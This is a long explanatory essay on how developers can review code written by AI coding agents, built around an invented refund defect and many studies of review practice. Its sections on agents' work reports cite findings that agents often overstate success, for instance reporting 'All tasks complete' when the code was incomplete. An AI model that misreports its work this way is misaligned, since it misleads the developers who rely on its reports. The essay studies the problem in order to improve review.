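Reviewers tend to start at the top of the file list. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that files shown later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after controlling for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. They then ran an experiment in which 106 people reviewed five files of similar length. One fault was in the first file and another in the last, and about half the participants saw those two files swapped.

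One fault was a corner case in which the code failed to give customers at membership level 2 their discount. When the file with this fault came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when the file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The other fault was a missing statement that made the program apply the wrong shipping cost. 52% found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters of them thought the order had made no difference to them.

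The refund defect is more like the missed discount, so it would probably be easier to overlook in the fourteenth file than in the first. But the effect may be smaller in ordinary work. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a file's position had almost no correlation (0.02) with later bug fixes, although their measure of bugs was crude and could have obscured a stronger link.

*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examines putting the largest change first instead of listing files alphabetically, but the largest change isn't always the riskiest, as the deleted check against duplicate payments showed. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes that review tools mark the risk of each part of a change, because code the model was unsure about looks the same as the rest. Until tools do this reliably, the team should tell the agent which areas are risky, because an agent that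 detects no problem with filing refunds by date won't flag that line.

### Plainer code

In the browser-game experiment, Balepur and colleagues also found that students understood their code better when the agent had written it more simply. They suggest using readability measures when training agents. Plain code probably helps because readers who don't have to decode a clever expression can concentrate on whether the rule is right.

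However, the experiment doesn't show that simplicity caused the better understanding. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned students to an agent or a chatbot, but not to simple or complicated code. All the agent users had the same model, so the differences in simplicity came partly from what each student asked for. A student who gave precise instructions may have received simpler code and also understood it better because of the thought they put into those instructions. Simpler code may also have led to easier questions. Researchers could test the effect of simplicity by randomly assigning people either a plain or a convoluted version of a program, with both versions behaving identically.

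Asking for plain code takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway. But even in simple code, such as the line that files refunds by date, readers won't notice a wrong assumption that they share.

### Asking an agent for reviewable work

A developer could give the agent instructions like these before it starts:

> Propose a list of separate changes before you write any code. Each should have one purpose, and the program must run after each one. Keep renaming, moving and reformatting apart from anything that changes behaviour. Put the code that stores or calculates money first, and tell me which file to open first. Reuse our existing names and patterns, and ask before adding a new one.

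Mechanical edits belong in their own change because a reviewer can check them quickly, largely by confirming that the same tests still pass. Reusing existing patterns leaves the reviewer less to learn and can also prevent faults. If the service already gives each payment its own number, an agent that numbered refunds the same way would not have filed them by date.

Agents can also split a change after finishing it, but the developer should check the result. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) merged each of 800 series of real commits into a single change and asked agents to separate the commits again. The best agent scored 0.46, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match with the original developers' grouping. A perfect score isn't the goal, because developers can reasonably split the same work in different ways. But the agents also made recognisable mistakes,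 such as grouping unrelated edits because they were in the same file.

Some edits can't be separated. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one edit renames an entry in a list of storage systems from "local" to "sqlite", and another changes the default choice to match. With only one of these edits, the program looks for an entry that doesn't exist and fails. When four existing methods were used to split changes, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the results included at least one version that couldn't run. Jiang and colleagues' own tool tries each version and regroups the edits if one fails. It divided the 131 changes into a median of eight commits each, taking less than five minutes per change on average. The tool checks only that a version's tests load, so a version that passes can still contain faults.

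### The refund change in four parts

The agent could divide the refund change as follows. The reading times are invented, based on rates of 200 lines an hour for close reading and 600 for a brief check.

| Part | Lines | What it does | Reading | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data change | 120 | Sets up how the service stores refunds | Close | 36 min |
| Refund rule | 180 | Limits and saves each refund, and calculates the balance | Close | 54 min |
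| Interface change | 100 | Adds the refund form that staff use | Brief | 10 min |
| Tests | 200 | Try the feature on sample invoices | Brief, except for the list of cases | 20 min |

The refund rule needs the closest reading because an error there changes what customers owe. The data change comes next. Most of it is routine, but a few lines define what distinguishes one refund from another, and they are hard to change once real refunds depend on them. Mistakes in the form are usually easy to see and correct. In the tests, the developer should mainly look for missing cases, such as two refunds on one day.

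This takes two hours, compared with three for reading all 600 lines closely. But if the developer needs ten minutes to get back into the work for each of the three later parts, and half an hour at the end to read the feature as a whole, the total is three hours again. Four separate pull requests could also mean waiting in four review queues. The split is worthwhile even if it saves no time, because the developer spends their most careful hour and a half on the 300 lines that handle money.

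### When the fault lies between the parts

Splitting can also hide the refund defect. Suppose the four parts become four pull requests with different reviewers. The first reviewer sees that the data change allows one record per invoice per day, and approves it on the assumption that the service will add up each day's refunds. The second sees that the refund rule replaces any existing record for the same refund, and approves it as a sensible precaution against someone clicking the button twice. Each part is reasonable under its reviewer's assumption, but together they erase an invoice's first refund when a second is issued the same day.

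A single reviewer can also miss this if several days pass between reviewing the parts. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and others in which people with greater working memory were better at finding faults that involve code in several places, though working memory mattered much less for other faults. A reviewer who approved the data change last Tuesday has to remember its one-record-a-day limit while reading the refund rule, which is harder than seeing both at once.

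The team can reduce this risk by putting the four parts in separate commits within one pull request, so that a reviewer reads them separately but approves them together. If the team prefers separate pull requests, one person should read the data change and the refund rule in the same sitting. The interface change should go last, because staff can't issue partial refunds without it. Before approving the interface change, the same person can try two refunds on one day in the assembled feature.

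If splitting changes into separate pull requests is hiding faults, the team will see bugs that nobody can explain from any one of the pull requests that caused them, and it should count these separately from ordinary bugs. The team can't detect the problem from the number of approvals, because a change split into four gets four approvals even if nobody has looked at the whole.

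## What to write down so that a reviewer can take the code over

A reviewer can't tell why the code files refunds by date, whatever order they read the refund change in. The company may allow only one refund per invoice per day. The date may also be there to stop a double click from paying a customer twice, or the agent may have copied the pattern from another file. The code would look the same in every case, but it is correct only if the company has the one-refund-per-day rule.

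Code shows what a program does. It usually leaves out:

- what the change is for
- which alternatives the author rejected, and why
- what the author assumed about customers, staff and other systems
- what nobody tested, since a missing test leaves no trace

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier analysis of 900 review discussions, which identified seven things reviewers want to know, including the reason for a change, whether another solution would be better, and whether the change is necessary. When a person wrote the code, reviewers could often ask them. An agent that starts a new session can suggest a likely reason for a line, but it has no access to the actual reason unless someone recorded it.

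### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Storey sorts the problems that make software hard to maintain into three kinds of debt. The refund examples here are invented.

| Debt | Where it is | What it makes harder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Changing the system | Three files each calculate the balance in their own way |
| Cognitive | In people's minds | Predicting what a change will do | Nobody knows which file to open when a balance is wrong |
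| Intent | In missing or outdated documents and tests | Knowing what the system should do | No record shows whether an invoice can have two refunds in a day |

Each kind can make the others worse. Newcomers can't accurately understand a system if nobody recorded its purpose. People who understand it poorly write worse code, and they can't record reasons they don't know.

Intent debt is the hardest to repair late. A developer can merge the three balance calculations next year, because everything they need is in the code, but the reason for filing refunds by date may be lost by then. Storey therefore recommends writing down intent when people make the decision. The signs she lists that a team has failed to do so include a system that behaves differently from what the people who commissioned it believe, and agents that produce technically correct changes that miss the point.

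Storey supports her model for classifying problems with argument and the case of her student team, not with measurements. It is still useful for choosing a remedy, since an agent can tidy code but can't supply a reason that nobody recorded. Some practitioners, she reports, object that a system's history doesn't matter, because developers can reconstruct whatever they need. They are right about a lot of code, but not about the refund feature, because developers can't learn from the code how often customers return goods.

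### What practitioners report about missing reasons

Developers often complain about this. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then randomly sampled 3,100 of the recent ones about code review. They used language models to label the passages, then worked largely by hand to build a theory from the labels, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

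They propose that not knowing the reasons behind code harms review in three ways. Reviewers work more slowly because they have to reconstruct the reasons. They also judge the code less well, even when they try hard, because they have nothing to compare it with. For example, a reviewer might notice that a second refund overwrites the first but not know whether anyone intended that. Finally, reviewers lose motivation. One practitioner called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

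Opinions like these are good evidence that developers experience the problem, and they suggest how it might work, but they can't show how much slower or worse reviews become. People who post about code review aren't typical developers, some of them sell review tools, and AI may have written some of the posts. A sample of 3,100 doesn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from who chose to post. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as something to test. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty diff, one with the author's reasons and one without, and compare how many in each group find the fault.

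### Comparing the forms

A team can record reasons in several places. The times in this table are rough guesses for a change like the refund feature.

| Form | Time to write | Time to read | How it goes out of date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request description | 10 minutes | 1 minute | Stays true of that change, but is hard to find later | Studies of accuracy; practitioners' opinions |
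| Short decision record | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | When someone reverses the decision | Expert argument |
| Specification | Hours | 20 minutes | Quickly, unless people update it with the code | A student course; small tests of AI reviewers |
| Tests named after business rules | 10 minutes each | Seconds per name | The test fails if the code breaks the rule | Expert argument |
| Code comments | 1 minute each | Seconds | Easily, because nothing checks them | Cases where comments misled readers |
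| Diagram | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | Quickly | Experiment on maintenance |
| Saved agent session | None | Hours | Stays true of that session | Proposal awaiting tests with reviewers |

The best-known controlled experiments on documentation and maintenance are older than coding agents. In a 1997 experiment by Eirik Tryggeseth, people with documentation needed about a fifth less time to work out how to make a change. In 2006, Erik Arisholm and colleagues tested diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. Once people were used to the notation, the diagrams helped them make more correct changes on complex tasks, but didn't save time overall. These experiments suggest that documentation can help, but they don't show which form helps most per minute of writing, so any ranking of forms relies partly on judgement.

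A test named after a business rule is probably the most useful thing to write down for the effort. A reader can learn the rule in seconds from a name like "two refunds on one day both reduce the balance", but not from "refund test 3". Unlike a document, the test also fails when the code stops following the rule. But it doesn't show why the rule exists, and someone has to think of the rule before they can write the test.

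A decision record is a short note of what the team decided, why, and what it chose not to do. Suppose one takes 15 minutes to write, and four developers work on refunds over the next two years. If each has an even chance of finding the record while it is still accurate, and finding it saves them 45 minutes, the record saves 4 × 0.5 × 45 = 90 minutes on average. A record of why someone renamed a variable would save no time. Teams should therefore reserve decision records for choices that are hard to reverse, such as how the service identifies a refund.

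Comments take little effort to write and are easy to find, and one of Balepur and colleagues' students said that comments showed where to add things. But readers can mistake a comment for evidence of what the code does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which a participant relied on a comment that described behaviour the code didn't have.

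A saved session records what the agent read, changed, ran and abandoned. Keeping it takes no effort, but it is often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues considered eleven questions that reviewers have, and judged that a reviewer can fully answer only one of them from a session, namely which agent, model and prompt produced the change. Most of the others can be partly answered. For instance, the session contains the agent's stated reason for an edit, but the reviewer still has to decide whether to believe it.

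Estes and colleagues propose adding a short extract from the agent session to the pull request, with each item linked to the step it came from. The extract would separate the agent's own explanations from the recorded results, and would show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was a script the agent had just written. They have not yet tested whether this helps reviewers reject faulty changes. In the meantime, a team can at least save the original prompt. In a study they cite, reviewers used the prompt as documentation and as a requirement to check the code against. The team should remove passwords and other secrets before sharing the extract or the prompt.

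### Writing the specification first

In specification-driven development, people and agents agree on a detailed specification before the agent writes any code. Having to think about the rules early ought to help people's understanding, but agents usually write the specification too.

*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a course for third-year students in Osaka, in which teams of three or four built web applications. Agents investigated each task, wrote a plan, produced the code and reviewed it, leaving documents along the way. Teachers stressed that students had to read these documents and be able to explain the code, and questioned each student about it at the progress reports.

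The students produced more code with the agents, but tended to carry on without fully understanding it. This shows that having a specification and being told to read it isn't enough to ensure understanding, although the students might have understood even less without one. Storey similarly warns that specifications and documents don't protect a team unless people keep actively using them.

A specification can also help an AI reviewer. Each experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short Python functions. Claude always found the textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule. When finding a bug required knowledge of a particular business and the reviewer had no specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed. Five functions are too few to estimate a rate, but the refund defect is the kind of bug that a written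 rule would help a reviewer find.

The invoicing team could get much of this benefit by writing half a page. Before the agent starts, the person requesting the partial refund feature could write down the rule for the balance and work through three or four examples by hand. They would have to decide what happens when a customer returns goods twice in a day, which they wouldn't have to do if they only approved an agent's ten-page specification.

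### How accurate agents' descriptions are

Agents write most descriptions of their own pull requests, and these are usually about the same subject as the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a strong mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of them. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They also classified by hand 432 descriptions with a partial or complete mismatch. In 45.4% of these, the main problem was that the description claimed changes that weren't in the diff, and in 22% it was that the description left out important changes.

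Other comparisons are also fairly reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale), but agents' summaries of whole pull requests matched slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88).

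However, these methods mostly check whether the text and the code are about the same things. Gong and colleagues' score compared the length of the description with the size of the change, and checked whether the files and the type of task matched. In a hand-checked sample, it missed 45% of the clear mismatches. A description saying that the refund feature keeps balances correct would probably pass even if the balances were wrong, since it would mention refunds and the diff would change refund code.

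Yang and colleagues took 435 reports that agents had given developers about their work and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. A report with one such claim could still be mostly right, since the reports they later used to test a detector contained about six checkable claims each. The 37% is much higher than Gong and colleagues' 1.7%, partly because one such claim was enough to count a report, and partly because Yang and colleagues studied reports from working sessions rather than pull-request descriptions.

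Most of the errors overstated success. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them, 69% did so. One agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes. Its tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but the code skipped the indexes for tables that already had a certain type of key. The refund defect is similar, because the feature works until a particular condition arises.

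Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined reports by agents that were building other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but a reviewer can reasonably trust "I did not test this" more than "everything works".

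Attaching evidence to a claim also helps. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) checked agents' claims that they had made programs faster and found that those backed by a benchmark held up more often than those backed only by reasoning.

A second agent can check a description against the session. When Yang and colleagues asked a model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. Their detector, which used the same model but looked for specific kinds of error, found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. This check is worth doing for important changes, but it only covers claims that the description makes, so it won't catch a description that never mentions two refunds on one day.

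### When an explanation replaces checking

An accurate description can still make a reviewer less careful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had 1,626 people judge the tone of beer and book reviews or answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI than alone. Adding explanations of its answers did not significantly improve on showing how confident the AI was, because the explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

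One reason may be that checking an explanation was as much work as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze, with suggested answers from an AI that was wrong about one time in five. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze.

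In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest maze, where finding the way alone was hard, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong answers. They could follow it and see it go through a wall. When the AI instead gave the same path as a written list ("left, left, up"), the benefit disappeared. In a small follow-up, making it more obvious where the path hit a wall reduced overreliance further.

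So the explanation helped when it made checking much easier, which fits the rule for when a reading is worthwhile. A maze is easier to check than code, because anyone can recognise a wall. Someone who reads that refunds use "robust duplicate protection" has nothing as recognisable to check the claim against.

Later results are mixed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and maths problems that they mostly couldn't solve, with an AI's answer that was wrong half the time. One group saw only the answers, and others saw different kinds of explanation. The paper's figures imply these approximate acceptance rates:

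| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 57% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The table supports this only weakly, because the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group without explanations (47.3%) and lowest in the group given arguments for and against (40.9%). But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

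In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI but didn't meaningfully improve average accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did find a clear benefit, on law-school admission questions. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 63% of the right ones and corrected 28% of the wrong ones. People who also saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89% of the right ones and corrected 48% of the wrong ones, which is still less than half. The explanations may have been easier to check there because the reader has the whole question on the page.

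Only one of these experiments used code review. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people real pull requests with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject them. People trusted the AI most when it gave review comments and explained them beside the relevant lines, but they agreed with it most often (89%) when it gave the comments without these explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that more explanation may have led people to question the AI more. The experiment didn't measure whether people caught bad recommendations, so it can't show which version made them better reviewers.

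A reviewer may accept a fluent explanation instead of checking the code, because it is easier to judge whether an explanation makes sense than whether the code is right. But an explanation that repeats the code's mistake will still make sense.

### A description that someone can check

*Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) defines a checkable statement as one that sets a condition the output either meets or doesn't, without the reader having to supply a further standard. The paper uses this definition to describe what people send an AI when its output is wrong, but the definition is also useful for notes to a reviewer. "Refunds work reliably" is not checkable in this sense, whereas "After refunds of 30 and 20, an invoice of 100 has a balance of 50" is, and a reviewer can try it in a minute.

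Here is a description of the refund change in fewer than 150 words:

> Staff can now refund part of an invoice when a customer returns only some of the goods. The balance must always equal the invoice total minus all refunds. For example, an invoice of 100 with refunds of 30 and 20 has a balance of 50. The code stores each refund under its invoice number and date, so that a double click can't pay a customer twice. This assumes that no invoice gets two refunds on one day. We rejected giving each refund its own number because that alone wouldn't stop a double click from issuing two refunds. Tests cover one refund, refunds on different days, and refunds larger than the balance. Nobody has tested refunds in a second currency. The best file to read first is the one that saves refunds. Hiding the refund form stops new refunds but doesn't reverse old ones.

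The sentence "This assumes that no invoice gets two refunds on one day" leads the reviewer to the fault. The expert would reject it even while skimming. The newcomer may not know whether it is true, but now knows to ask the support staff, who can answer without reading any code. The newcomer can then try the example, where entering both refunds on the same day gives a balance of 80 instead of 50.

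Without that sentence, the description would do harm, because the remark about double clicks makes filing refunds by date look like a careful choice and the list of tests looks thorough. The description doesn't list two refunds on one day as untested, because whoever wrote it hadn't thought of that case.

An agent may not state the assumption unless asked, either. A developer can get closer to it by asking, "For each record this code saves, when would it treat two different events as the same one?" The agent can answer from the code alone, but it may also list a dozen harmless assumptions, so someone who knows the business has to pick out the ones that matter.

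This suggests having the person who asked for the feature write the purpose, the rule and the example before the agent starts, so that these come from people and not from the finished code. The agent can draft the rest, since it can quickly list what it stored, tested and left out. The developer who will answer for the change then checks the draft against the code and rewrites the paragraph on assumptions in their own words, which might take ten minutes. Storey warns that if AI writes all the documentation, a team can appear to understand a system that nobody has thought about. She also notes that some practitioners value documentation mainly for the understanding people gain by writing it.

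A team's change descriptions are failing if reviewers keep asking why a change exists, or if newcomers are still lost after reading them. A lack of questions is harder to interpret, because reviewers who only skim the description won't ask any. The team can check a few merged changes each month to see whether their descriptions state an assumption that could turn out to be false, or only list what the agent did, which the diff already shows.

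## Carrying out the review

The developer who will answer for the refund change now has it in four parts, with a description of its purpose, and still has to find out whether the code works. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Write down what the change should do, before reading the code.
2. List what could go wrong.
3. Read the parts of the code where it could go wrong.
4. For each risk, run a test that would fail if the fault were there.
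5. Compare each result with the expected one.
6. Approve the change, send it back, or ask someone who knows more.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure. The case for it comes mostly from the experiment Dissanayake and colleagues ran after their interviews. That experiment recorded how far people got when they checked an agent's work in their own way.

### Where people missed silent defects

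Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks, such as totalling members' charges or merging class timetables. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function straight into the participant's file. Two of the six functions were correct, two failed the supplied tests, and two passed the tests despite a defect. Participants had to get the supplied tests to pass, but they were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements.

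This gave 71 usable attempts at a task with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%).

| Stage | Attempts that got this far | Attempts that got no further |
|---|---|---|
| Started a task with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the supplied tests |
| Made some extra check | 65 | 23 made only general checks |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a risk unrelated to the defect |
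| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 didn't recognise it |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 didn't manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 by another route | |

In more than half of the 43 failed attempts, people made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. When people checked a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts (65%), compared with 2 of the other 31. Skill probably explains part of this gap, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. However, these groups had only six and seven people.

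Participants saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the other three. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although they were no more likely to make an extra check. Their checks seem to have been better targeted, and they recognised the defect more often. Practice and suspicion may also have helped. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

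A visible failure also made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1 of 11 result, and over the whole session people did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). This is a hint at most, but it fits the older finding that people check less after a run of successes. One advantage of a fixed set of steps is that a reviewer can follow it even when nothing has gone wrong recently.

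### State what the change should do

For the refund change, the reviewer might write the rule for the balance in their own words and note that refunds of 30 and 20 on an invoice of 100 should leave 50. This takes about five minutes. A reviewer who can't do it should talk to whoever asked for the feature before reading any code.

The reason to write this down first is that a persuasive description can make one refund a day look like the rule.

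Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a similar idea on a much simpler task. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing them, click a button to see them, or wait 30 seconds. Taken together, these three obstacles made people follow wrong suggestions less often, but people still followed some.

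That is only moderate support for deciding first, because the main result combines it with the other two obstacles, and because people can judge a plate of food in seconds. The experiment also gives a reason to keep this step short. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the obstacles helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. Reviewers will probably skip a step they dislike. If a reviewer's statement of the rule repeats the wording of the agent's description, the reviewer probably wrote it after reading that description.

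### List what could go wrong

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, how many people found a defect depended heavily on the defect. Twelve people attempted each of these three tasks:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed it | Average confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 | 4.50 |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member from their second class | 3 | 4.08 |
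| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 | 4.08 |

The attendance defect most resembles the one in the invoicing service. The function was supposed to ignore duplicate check-ins, but it recorded only which members had checked in, not which class they were in. Both programs treat a second real event as a repeat of the first. Reviewers who wait for something to look odd will tend to miss faults like this, because removing duplicates is sensible.

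It is more productive to start from the events that the code has to handle. These questions suit most changes that store something:

- What if it happens twice, on purpose or by accident?
- What happens at the limits, such as a refund of the whole invoice?
- What if two events arrive in the wrong order?
- What if the program stops halfway, after paying the customer but before saving the refund?

The evidence that such lists help is thin. In one experiment, 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, most with little experience of code review, looked for defects in code changes. Some worked without help, some used an 18-item checklist, and some used a guided version that took them through the items for one piece of code at a time. For every defect, the checklist had at least one relevant item, but on average the developers found only 12.5% of the defects in a small change, and 7.5% and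 2.4% in two large ones.

The plain checklist seemed to help with one of the large changes and the guided version with the small one, but neither helped consistently. People with the guided version took about half an hour longer over the whole experiment. Everyone found so little that the experiment can't show much about which aid is better. The developers answered fewer than half of the questions about the large changes correctly, so many of them may not have understood the code well enough for any list to help. The newcomer on the invoicing team could have the same problem.

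A list of four questions is worth using because it takes only ten minutes, though no one has shown that it works. If reviewers write down the same risks for every change, the list has stopped working.

### When to open an AI reviewer's comments

By this point an AI reviewer has usually commented on the change, and the human reviewer may be tempted to use its comments as the list of risks. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of starting from such comments. In the study, 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They started some reviews with comments from GPT-4 and others without any comments.

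The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised and looked mostly at the places it pointed to. They reported a larger number of minor problems than people who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones. They didn't save time or feel more confident.

The result about serious problems is probably out of date. GPT-4 was a much weaker reviewer than current models, and Yang and colleagues found that the best of these identified most of the known bugs in their benchmark. However, Tufano and colleagues also tested a condition that didn't depend on the model's ability. They wrote reviews that correctly identified every planted problem and told the developers that a tool had generated them. The developers still took as long as people working alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also still concentrated on the places the comments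 pointed to. Better comments should therefore help people find more faults in those places, but may not help much with the rest of the change.

The order of work can reduce this problem. The AI reviewer can run first, and the agent can fix the faults it finds before a person starts. The team's tool then hides any remaining comments until the human reviewer has written their own list. This avoids most of the time wasted when a person looks for faults the AI has already found. When the human reviewer opens the comments, risks that appear only on their own list deserve the most attention, since nobody else has looked at them.

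### Read the risky part

A reviewer with a list of risks can go straight to the code that each one concerns. For "What if it happens twice?", the reviewer goes to the code that saves a refund and checks how the service tells two refunds apart. In the refund change, it uses the invoice number and the date. A reviewer who reads that line with the question in mind has a good chance of stopping at it, even in the fourteenth file.

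Reading like this can look like inactivity. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, but the recordings can't confirm this.

Many reviewers now ask a chatbot to explain unfamiliar code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention this takes. Twenty students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, half of them with a chatbot on a second screen. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button when they felt it. People press more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention.

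With the chatbot, the students reacted 11.2% more slowly, but they didn't rate the work as any harder. They scored about the same on a quiz about the programs, 3.22 out of 4 compared with 3.23 without the chatbot. The quiz was too easy to settle whether the chatbot helps, since students got full marks on about half of the programs. Their reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. White and colleagues suspect that the students had formed a weaker mental picture of the code and had to work harder to answer. That is plausible, but slower reactions can also mean that people are more engaged.

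The students' accounts are more directly useful to a reviewer. Most used the explanation as a guide while they read the code. About a quarter read it instead of the code, including one who "almost exclusively read the LLM output". A reviewer who does this can't notice anything the explanation leaves out. It is safer to ask the chatbot where to look ("Which lines decide whether two refunds are the same?") and then read those lines, though the experiment didn't test that habit separately.

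### Run a test that could fail

Here is what correct code and the agent's code do with an invoice of 100. The first three tests came with the refund change:

| Test | Correct code | The agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of 30 | Balance 70 | Balance 70 |
| Refunds of 30 and 20 on different days | Balance 50 | Balance 50 |
| One refund of 120 | Refused | Refused |
| Refunds of 30 and 20 on one day | Balance 50 | Balance 80 |

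Correct and faulty code give the same results on the tests in the first three rows, so those tests cannot detect this defect. The test in the last row takes about two minutes to run by hand.

Passing the tests is stronger evidence that a change is sound when fewer faulty changes would also pass. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes have a serious fault, and that nine of those ten pass the tests along with all 90 sound changes. Then 9 of the 99 changes that pass are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 9%. If only two of the ten faulty changes passed, a pass would lower it to about 2%. A reviewer can't know these numbers for a real change, but they can ask what fault would make each test fail. If they can't think of one on their list, the test doesn't help with those risks.

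One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said of the supplied tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the requirements mentioned mixing capital and small letters, but the supplied example never did. When that participant tried an input that mixed them, the code failed.

Several people asked the agent to check its own work or to handle any unusual cases. This takes almost no effort and may catch slips, but it is weak evidence that the code is right. If the agent's code assumes that no invoice gets two refunds in a day, its review and any new tests will probably rely on the same assumption, so the tests can pass even if the assumption is wrong.

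A reviewer can make the agent's help more independent. They can give a new session the rule about balances without the code, and ask it for sequences of refunds that a carelessly written program might get wrong. They can also tell an AI reviewer to explore the project beyond the diff. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, prompts of this kind improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

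### Reading the agent's tests

Reviewers could save time by reading the agent's tests and judging whether they check for the right results. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) found that people are not very good at this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. In the experiment, 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, saw short Python functions with assertions written by a language model and decided whether each assertion was correct.

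Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Programming experience didn't predict who did better. One function returned the items common to two lists, without repeats. Its wrong assertion failed when an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the people who saw the assertion rejected it.

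These rates mean that "it looks right to me" is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If one assertion in ten is wrong and a programmer from this experiment accepts one of them, the chance that the accepted assertion is wrong falls only from 10% to about 7%. The figure would be different at work, partly because half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and people may be less suspicious when mistakes are rarer. Natural-language comments on the assertions didn't help overall, and comments that left something out made people more confident than no comment did.

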